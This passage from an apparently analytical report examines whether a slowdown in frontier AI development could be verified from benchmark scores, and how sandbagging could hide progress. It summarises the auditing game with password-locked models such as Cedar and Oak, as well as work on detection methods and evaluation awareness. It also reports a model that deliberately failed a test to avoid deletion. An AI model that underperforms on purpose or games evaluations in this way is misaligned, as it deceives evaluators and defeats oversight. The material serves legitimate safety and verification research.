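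A milder slowdown takes much longer to show. If the pace falls by a quarter, so that the doubling time goes from 4 months to 5.3, the gap below the old trend grows by only one doubling every 16 months, and the slowdown takes about 21 months to show. If Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining simply postponed the next model, that model would be about a third of a doubling below the old trend. This is half a standard error, which is too small for anyone to detect from a time horizon.

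### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The expected score reaches the edge of the interval after eleven months. The actual score could land on either side, so if a developer has halved its pace, there is only about an even chance that the slowdown will show by then. For an 80% chance, the gap has to reach 2.8 standard errors, which takes 15 months.

The bell curve is also a rough fit. In doublings, the distance from 16 hours up to 55 is almost twice the distance from 16 down to 8.5. The upper side of the interval is the one that matters, because a score shows that a developer has slowed only if it rules out the higher figure predicted by the old trend. If we use only that side, a halved pace takes 14 months to show and a stop takes seven.

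Several scores are better than one for detecting a slowdown, but they help less than might be expected because the first few come when the gap from the old trend is still small. Suppose the developers in an agreement were all on the same trend, all slow down at the same time, and together release one model a month. If the errors in their scores are independent, a halved pace shows up after about seven months.

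The errors are unlikely to be independent, since every model attempts the same tasks. If the tasks make every model look 30% better than it is, the error cancels when readers compare new scores with the old trend. METR's intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks each time, so they overstate the uncertainty in such comparisons. But the newest models' scores depend on the few longest tasks, which provide little information about older models. If METR has misjudged the length of those tasks, all the new scores will be off in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the error.

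| Evidence, with Mythos Preview's standard error | Months to show a halved pace | Months to show a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 11 | 5 |
| One score, with an 80% chance of detection | 15 | 8 |
| One score, half of its error variance shared with the old trend | 8 | 4 |
| A score every month, independent errors | 7 | 4 |
| A score every month, half of the error variance common to the new scores | 8 | 5 |

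All of these rows assume that the old trend is known. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Allowing for similar statistical uncertainty in the slope of the old trend adds only about a month to the time a halved pace takes to appear.

The measured doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. With the same enlarged task set, METR got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Its trend since 2019, which also uses older estimates, gives 197 days. A developer that halved its pace from the 89-day trend would be doubling every 178 days, still faster than the trend since 2019. Rivals could accuse it of racing while it claimed to have slowed by half, and both would be citing METR's figures correctly. The parties would have to agree on a baseline before the slowdown began.

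Errors that grow with task length are a further problem because they change the slope of the whole trend. When METR moved to the enlarged task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks changed. A change of that size would not hide a halving of the pace, but it could hide or imitate a slowdown of a fifth. ErnestScribbler found the trend fairly robust to the choice of human times, with doubling times moving less than 10% in every variation tried. However, the available data could not test for one possible bias, that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

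METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusual access to the company, found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This finding is a useful check on these calculations because it measured a real change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison is with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and the interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. So about a year after the pace seems to have doubled, a well-informed outsider could tell that it had increased, but not whether the speed-up was slight or threefold. I expect a halving would be about as hard to measure precisely.

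### The wait compared with the gap between releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added Claude models on six dates between April 2025 and May 2026, or about once every two and a half months. A developer that halved its pace would therefore release about four more models before a single score was likely to show the slowdown.

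If their errors are independent, the four scores together give about a three-in-four chance of detecting a halved pace by the fourth release, compared with about an even chance from the last score alone. Using all four doesn't make the slowdown detectable much earlier, because the score gap between the normal and halved pace is well under one standard error at the first two releases. Two or three months without a new high score are not evidence of a slowdown, since ordinary development also produces no new high scores between releases.

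METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model because it has to set up access, choose suitable tools, rerun tasks that break and have several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. It also skips some models. At one point its list included Mythos Preview but had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. The delay is longer if a developer uses a model internally for months before anyone publishes a score.

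### Saturation as false slowing

If a model's odds of solving a typical benchmark question double every four months, a score that starts at 50% rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97% and 98%. The first four months add 17 points and the last four add fewer than two, although the model has improved at the same rate throughout. A reader who looked only at the points would see a dramatic slowdown. Converting the scores to odds corrects for this in principle, but near the top the result depends on the few questions the model still gets wrong, and one error in the answer key can affect it more than months of progress.

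A time horizon saturates when a model passes most of the longest tasks. The data then no longer determine the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and the estimate depends increasingly on the shape of the assumed curve. Mythos Preview was near this point, and when METR added it to the chart in May 2026, METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If testers report each new model as "at least 16 hours", the entries will be the same whether a developer has stopped advancing or is advancing quickly.

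This undermines the 11-month calculation for Mythos Preview. To show that a developer had slowed, testers would have to distinguish a horizon of 41 hours from one of 104 hours, but the longest task in the set took about 30 hours. They could not have done this with that task set, however long they waited.

The relation between task length and difficulty can also make a developer's pace appear to change when it hasn't, even well below the ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI models and compared this with how long it takes people. Between two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer improving at a steady rate would cover the first stretch quickly and the second slowly, so it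 would appear to have slowed. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between length and difficulty to follow a straight line for longer tasks either. One remedy is to plot the horizon next to their direct estimate of ability, which draws on a model's results across all the tasks.

### What gaps in testing do to an estimate

Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale and that tests can be ranked by the level of danger they detect. An AI system always fails tests above its true level. Below that level, the tests may or may not catch what it can do, and a sensitivity function *r*(*y*) describes how good they are at each level *y*. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is *Y*, the chance that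 the estimate is no higher than some lower level *x* is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *Y*.

Better tests between *x* and *Y* reduce the chance of missing everything in that range. Where there are no tests, *r* is zero, so that part of the range adds nothing to the chance of detection.

Applied to time horizons, this shows how a lack of long tasks would affect the estimate. If the scale counts doublings and the sensitivity is 2 per doubling at every level, the estimate is on average half a doubling too low. Parties who want to know when a model passes 16 hours have an even chance of detecting it once the model is 0.35 doublings past that point, which takes 1.4 months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

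Without the tests between 16 and 64 hours, the estimate stays flat for the eight months the model's true horizon takes to climb through that range. By the time the model reaches 64 hours, the average error has grown from half a doubling to two and a half doublings. It takes 9.4 months instead of 1.4 to have an even chance of detecting that the model has passed 16 hours. When the model reaches the tests above 64 hours, the estimate jumps, so a developer progressing at a steady pace appears to stop and then speed up sharply.

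Bova and his co-authors simulated such cases and found that testing fails when the estimate grows more biased and when crossed thresholds take longer to detect. They trace both problems to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers, which can stop people from building good tests or acting on the results. They recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for much more severe capabilities, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

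The model is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult to estimate. The model also assumes that a system can never pass a test above its true level, so tests can only underestimate it. Time-horizon estimates can be too high as well as too low, so the model is more useful for understanding missed progress than false alarms. Its single scale also fits poorly when AI systems improve quickly at coding but slowly at tasks that need judgement.

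### The cost of longer tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

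The new tasks can measure the frontier again, though perhaps not for long. With an error like Mythos Preview's and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a halving of the pace would take just under ten months to detect. In that time, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 260 hours on the old trend, or six and a half working weeks. The test would need enough tasks around that length to show that a model developed at the slower pace could not do them.

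Timing people on such tasks takes a lot of working time. For their original 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Thirty new tasks of 100 hours each, with four attempts at each, would take 12,000 hours, nearly five times as much. Many attempts also fail. In one part of the original data, only 286 of 558 succeeded. Testers can estimate the lengths instead, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but this reintroduces the error that the new tasks were meant to reduce.

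Automatically graded tasks take less work to score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark it made with Epoch AI, in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Models can already complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. But models are strongest at this kind of work because they can easily check their progress, so a time horizon based on it would overstate what they can do on other kinds of work.

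The November update therefore includes more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they can't show a change of pace either until some models start to pass.

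Adding tasks partway through an agreement also breaks the series, since scores from the old and new sets are not directly comparable. Testers can reconnect the series by running earlier models on the new tasks, if those models are still available. In January METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Parties to a slowdown agreement would need to keep their old models available for retesting, starting with the ones that set the baseline.

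## Experiments on deliberate underperformance

Estimates of how long a slowdown takes to show in test scores all assume that every model did its best. Since 2024, researchers have tested how safe that assumption is by building models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose, and asking colleagues to identify them. In the most thorough of these experiments, the colleagues did worse than chance. The same experiment produced a method that recovered the hidden ability from both sandbagging models, but only testers who are allowed to train the model themselves can use it.

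### Developer sandbagging and model sandbagging

Sandbagging can start with the developer or with the model. In an imaginary case of developer sandbagging, a company called WordMill discovers that its model, Mill-1, is far better than people at changing political opinions. Mill-1 has to pass a regulator's tests before release. WordMill knows which tests the regulator uses, so it trains Mill-1 to do badly on the persuasion test. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, installing software that cut emissions only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

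Mill-2 has goals of its own. It is able to copy itself off WordMill's servers, but when WordMill tests for this ability, Mill-2 makes deliberate mistakes so that nobody modifies or deletes it. This is model sandbagging, and it deceives WordMill too. WordMill trains Mill-3 to care about profit, among other things, and Mill-3 infers that it can best serve this goal by scoring below the evaluation's threshold. This case is harder to classify because Mill-3 chooses to underperform, but WordMill's training gave it the motive. An outsider might never learn whether WordMill intended Mill-3 to underperform.

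For a rival reading shared scores, sandbagging by the developer matters more than sandbagging by the model. A developer whose model is deceiving it has good reason to find out and can give testers whatever access they need. A developer that arranged the low score wants to keep that hidden, and it controls the testers' access. Model sandbagging is still a problem for a slowdown agreement, because a company could exceed a capability limit without knowing it. A racing company might also suspect that its model is holding back and choose not to investigate.

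### The first demonstrations

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, gave the first systematic demonstration of deliberate underperformance. Van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on dangerous-capability evaluations while keeping up their performance on general, harmless ones, and the models could do this. Such selective failure is harder to spot than failure on every test, because the model looks capable but not dangerous, and it leaves the model useful to its owner.

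In one experiment, researchers trained models to hide a specific ability unless the prompt contained a password. The password lets researchers confirm that the ability is still there, so most later experiments have used one too. Although the training questions were synthetic, the models also underperformed on established benchmarks outside the training data, such as WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models could also aim for a particular score. A developer with such a model could report results that matched whatever pace a slowdown agreement had set.

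Imitating a weaker model's actual answers was harder, and van der Weij and colleagues report only "mediocre success" at it. Testers might therefore be able to detect a model that matches a weaker model's score but makes different mistakes.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways other researchers have tried to recover hidden abilities. Greenblatt, Hofstätter and their respective colleagues found that training a password-locked model on a few correct demonstrations usually restores its hidden abilities. Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it sometimes made a sandbagging model perform better, presumably by disrupting whatever was causing it to underperform.

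Models have also underperformed without being told to. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes one case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied whether testers could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking exercises, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe.

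A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. The other three had to score within five points of the models the red team built them from, but the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the searchers.

The blue team had the models' weights and a small reference model that it knew to be benign, and it could change any input. It could not compare the five models' scores with one another or try to identify the public models behind them. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations of a test.

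| Model | What it was | Blue team's belief that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Strong model imitating a much weaker one on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Strong model holding back only on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
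| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right about one of the five models, Oak, which it suspected of sandbagging. It was so confident in Cedar, which was also sandbagging, that it named Cedar the only model fit to deploy. When training was allowed, the team was right about two models, identifying Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as benign, but it stopped suspecting Oak. To win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and 50% or less for each benign one, so it probably exaggerated its confidence.

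The false-alarm rate was three out of three in the first phase and two out of three in the second. With only three benign models, even three false alarms are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, at which all three models would be wrongly flagged 5% of the time. The red team had also designed these models to look suspicious. In an earlier trial game, whose benign models lacked such suspicious features, the blue team raised no false alarms, caught one of the two sandbagging models and had moderate suspicions about the other. The final game therefore shows how badly detection can go against a determined opponent, but it doesn't estimate how often testers would accuse an ordinary honest company.

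### Why reading the answers failed

The red team built Cedar from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, and trained it to answer as the 8-billion-parameter version would unless the password was present. One test question lists some furniture, a clarinet, a flute, five trombones and several other instruments, and asks for the number of instruments. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one item and answered 8. The real 8-billion-parameter model made the same mistake but answered 6.

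Cedar's wrong answer gives no sign that a stronger model produced it. In the trial game, one sandbagging model had learned from examples of a model told to underperform, and it sometimes made mistakes that were obviously intentional. Cedar learned from a small, weak model, so its mistakes were ordinary. The blue team read transcripts by hand and used AI agents to search for inconsistencies, but found no suspicious behaviour in Cedar. Mahran proved that no tester can detect a perfect imitation from behaviour alone. Cedar's imitation was not perfect, since its answer to the trombone question differed from the small model's, but it was good enough to avoid the blue team's suspicion.

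Reading the transcripts also made benign models seem suspicious. One of the AI agents flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original to compare it with but still found Yew's behaviour suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected better from a model of its apparent size. Rivals could easily make the same mistake about a company that really had slowed down, expecting a stronger model from a company with so much computing power and taking its weak results as a sign of cheating.

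Changing the prompts did not help much either. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model. Oak gained eight points on the hacking exercises, which correctly suggested that it was sandbagging, but the team never found a principled way to tell whether a gain indicated sandbagging.

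### What the better methods required

The methods that did better needed access to the model's internal workings or permission to train it.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Test outputs | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on benign models |
| Changing prompts | Ability to run the model | Gains did not separate sandbagging from benign models |
| Deception probes | Internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, but also reacted to harmless habits |
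| Adding noise | Weights | Small gains, including on tasks without sandbagging |
| Training on the same test | Permission to train, plus a correct demonstration | Restored both sandbagging models, and improved some benign ones |
| Training on a different test | Permission to train | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak |

A deception probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained its probes on the activity of models playing honest or dishonest characters, then applied them during the tests. Cedar's readings were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team had no good way to confirm that they were measuring deception. It therefore gave the readings little weight and failed to identify Cedar as underperforming. The probe for Oak didn't work at all, which the team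 noticed because the readings didn't rise even when it told Oak to underperform.

Training was the most effective method. For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been underperforming the most. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

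A large gain after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, because training can also teach a model new skills. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, but its password unlocked only 13. A single demonstration raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by ten points on the science questions. A single demonstration also raised most models' tic-tac-toe scores dramatically, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

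The demonstration also has to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar was holding back almost everywhere. Oak held back on only one kind of task, and training it on other kinds made no difference to its hacking score. For open-ended research, which would matter most in a slowdown agreement, testers may have no correct demonstration to use. They could reward good attempts instead, but that doesn't work if the model never makes one.

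Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend training the model on the test itself as the short-term remedy. This suits a slowdown agreement fairly well, because a rival wants to know how capable the model is, and a score after training is a better guide to that whether or not anyone had been cheating. It also means nobody has to make an accusation first. The difficulty is getting the developer to let outsiders train its newest model.

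### Looking for scores that are too low

Neuropsychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by asking them questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 50 questions, a guesser would get 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 attempts.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested deliberate underperformance in three small language models. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics, with ten options per question, so guessing would give a score of 10%. Cacioli then told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. If they had picked out the right answers and avoided them, their scores would have fallen below 10%. No model scored below 10% in any subject,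 and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. They gave the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did comply, but mostly by choosing options from the middle of the list. It picked E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which answer was correct. This moved its scores towards chance but not below it. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

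Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when given a more specific instruction. Qwen scored 2.4% in economics when told to pick the option least likely to be correct. So both models had the ability, but they didn't use it when told to "deliberately underperform". Cacioli suggests looking instead for a change in which answer letters a model favours, which would have exposed Llama immediately. That requires honest answers from the same model for comparison, which a rival who suspects a developer of sandbagging doesn't have.

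Larger models might well behave differently, as Cacioli acknowledges. Even among people who fake symptoms, few score below chance, so passing the test is weak evidence of honest effort. A more basic problem for a slowdown agreement is that a developer has no reason to aim for a score below chance. It would want the score of a respectable model from a year ago, which is far above chance. Cedar would probably have passed this test too, because it was copying a model that was trying to get the answers right.

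### Models that know they are in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, would allow the model to underperform in the test and work normally elsewhere. Such awareness has become very common. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

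A model's written reasoning may show only part of this awareness. IAPS cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned its awareness in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internal workings as well as its text.

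None of this shows that the models underperformed. A model that recognises a test might try harder, as students usually do in an exam. To show sandbagging, testers would need evidence that the model could have done better and that its belief about the test lowered its score, and the 96% figure doesn't show either.

Anthropic's own tests come closer, though they concern conduct more than ability. The company used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to check whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about the direction or size of the change in behaviour, so readers have no figure with which to adjust a score for evaluation awareness.

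*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a line at the start of the prompt told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task contained a tempting shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They suggest that a model that suspects a test could score lower without hiding any ability, if it behaves better by avoiding a shortcut that the grader counts as a success.

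A model that tries to manipulate a test may misjudge it. The trade news site Forkast describes an Apollo Research sandbagging test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted. In about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring, so its strategies failed. Apollo Research has also become more cautious about inferring motives from such patterns. It had noticed a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of tests and its non-deceptive behaviour, but *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* says the organisation no longer considers this clear evidence that one depended on the other.

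### METR's check of GPT-5

The best-known attempt to rule out sandbagging by a leading model is METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, before the model's release. METR used an AI system to review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote while it worked. Partly because of this review, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could detect misconduct that appeared in the text.

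Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning would reveal a complicated plan. METR gave models problems they could solve only with a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. Deciding which questions to fail, and how to fail them plausibly, might also require written reasoning. But METR's experiment was in 2025, and AISI's December report finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

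Even a perfect reading of the reasoning would have missed Cedar's underperformance, because the red team had trained the weaker answers into it directly and its reasoning would contain no decision to underperform. METR's review is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 did not underperform on its own initiative, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI did not make it underperform. To address that second possibility, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but they came from OpenAI itself. Sato, who works at METR, says that the published report left out details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the reasoning, but that the omissions did not affect the conclusions.

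METR continued this practice in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and updated its own answers to a similar questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. This arrangement can work well enough when the developer also wants to know whether its model is deliberately underperforming, but a rival who suspects the developer itself would want someone else to approve the report.

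### From trained models to real developers

Taylor and colleagues note that their red team, which trained models directly to underperform, represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators better than it represents a model that decides by itself to hold back. The auditing game is therefore more informative about sandbagging by developers, the kind that matters most to rivals. It shows that three or four people with an openly available model can hide an ability from a competent team with weeks' worth of working time. At a real company, very few employees might need to know why the scores were low. But many more would use the full-strength model every day, and some would notice that the published scores didn't match it.

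A real developer would have some advantages over the red team. The red team was not allowed to train its models against methods that read internal activity, and earlier research has shown that such training can work. Outside testers also usually have less access than the blue team did. METR, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface, without access to its weights. But Cedar and Oak only had to get through five tests with clear right answers. An agreement based on time horizons would use tasks that take people days, and a model would have to imitate a weaker one convincingly through hundreds of steps. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hold back for other reasons, so the game may somewhat overstate how well training recovers hidden capabilities.

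In the earlier example of companies A and B, hiding would produce a flat score 90% of the time. These experiments bear only on that figure, not on how likely a developer is to cheat. Given the results of the auditing game, 90% is plausible when outsiders see only the model's answers, but a lower figure is plausible when they can train the model.

A developer may also need to hide a smaller gap than the one in the game. Cedar passed for a model with about one-ninth of its parameters. If a developer kept its old pace for 11 months instead of halving it, its models' time horizon would be only about two and a half times as long. Training might not show whether a developer is hiding a gap of that size, because a single demonstration was enough to raise a benign model's score by ten points.

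## How testing effort changes the score

A developer can get a low score from a model without tampering with it, by putting little effort into the test. It might allow one attempt instead of ten, set a small budget or provide only basic tools. On one benchmark, changing the software around a model moved its score by 80 percentage points. On a set of hacking tasks, a bigger budget and a second try raised performance by about as much as ten months of ordinary progress. Effects of this size could easily hide a slowdown or be mistaken for one.

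### What moves the score of an unchanged model

A model that refuses a task fails it, even if it could have done it. Commercial models refuse many requests about hacking or biology, so testers who want to measure full ability ask the developer to switch the safeguards off. Sometimes testers can get past a refusal by asking again, as they did when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few reverse-engineering tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Prompts can also raise a score by a few points, as they did for Oak in the auditing game.

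The scaffold, or harness, often matters more. It is the program that runs a model as an agent by passing on the task, carrying out the model's tool calls and determining what the model remembers. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold has the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another splits the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third makes the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools.

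On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only six points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Some of the difference may come from tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set. In an older result that Starace cites, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software bugs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, a similarly large gap.

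In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, measured how token budgets and repeated attempts affect scores. They gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they raised the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. A model could summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it received only an acknowledgement.

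Larger budgets substantially raised scores in hacking, advanced mathematics, expert questions and command-line work. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark on which McFadyen and colleagues studied them. Knowing whether an answer was correct helped most on the expert questions and on fixing software. A developer would often have this feedback when its model writes code, because it can run the code's tests, but rarely when the model does open-ended research.

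McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets. A budget that suited the models of 2025 will therefore miss more of what each later model can do. If testers keep that budget, scores may rise more slowly even if development has not slowed and nobody intended to mislead.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. When the researchers reran the failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months. Some of the gain came from giving the model a second chance at each task it had failed, not from the budget alone.

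Spending more on testing improves scores more reliably on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents on attack and defence. Larger budgets raised success on the attack tasks, though unevenly, by letting agents explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On the defensive investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a fairly low cost, and agents that spent more did not reliably do better.

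Further training can raise a score too, even when the model has nothing to hide, as Baobab showed in the auditing game.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and the score compares a model's efficiency with that of people. The model scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

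The setups differ mostly in how much the model can remember. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% despite having solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

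OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarizes a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out settings specific to one provider so that the comparison between companies is fair, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. In September it began to publish results from both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

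| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

At low effort, the setup alone changes the score by 80 points. Spending is also a poor measure of how hard a tester tried, since the standard setup cost more at every effort level and produced a lower score.

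The standard setup shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapted setup shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A rival who wants to know what OpenAI can do with GPT-6 Astra needs the adapted result. But the adapted setup could show almost no further progress, because OpenAI's best score there was already 99.9% in September. By November it had risen to 100%, while OpenAI's best score in the standard setup had risen from 62.7% to 70.3%.

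The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for using the 99.9% score to announce the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. A company selling a model naturally quotes the higher score, but under a slowdown agreement it would prefer the 62.7%, which is just as accurate.

### The test of Kimi K3

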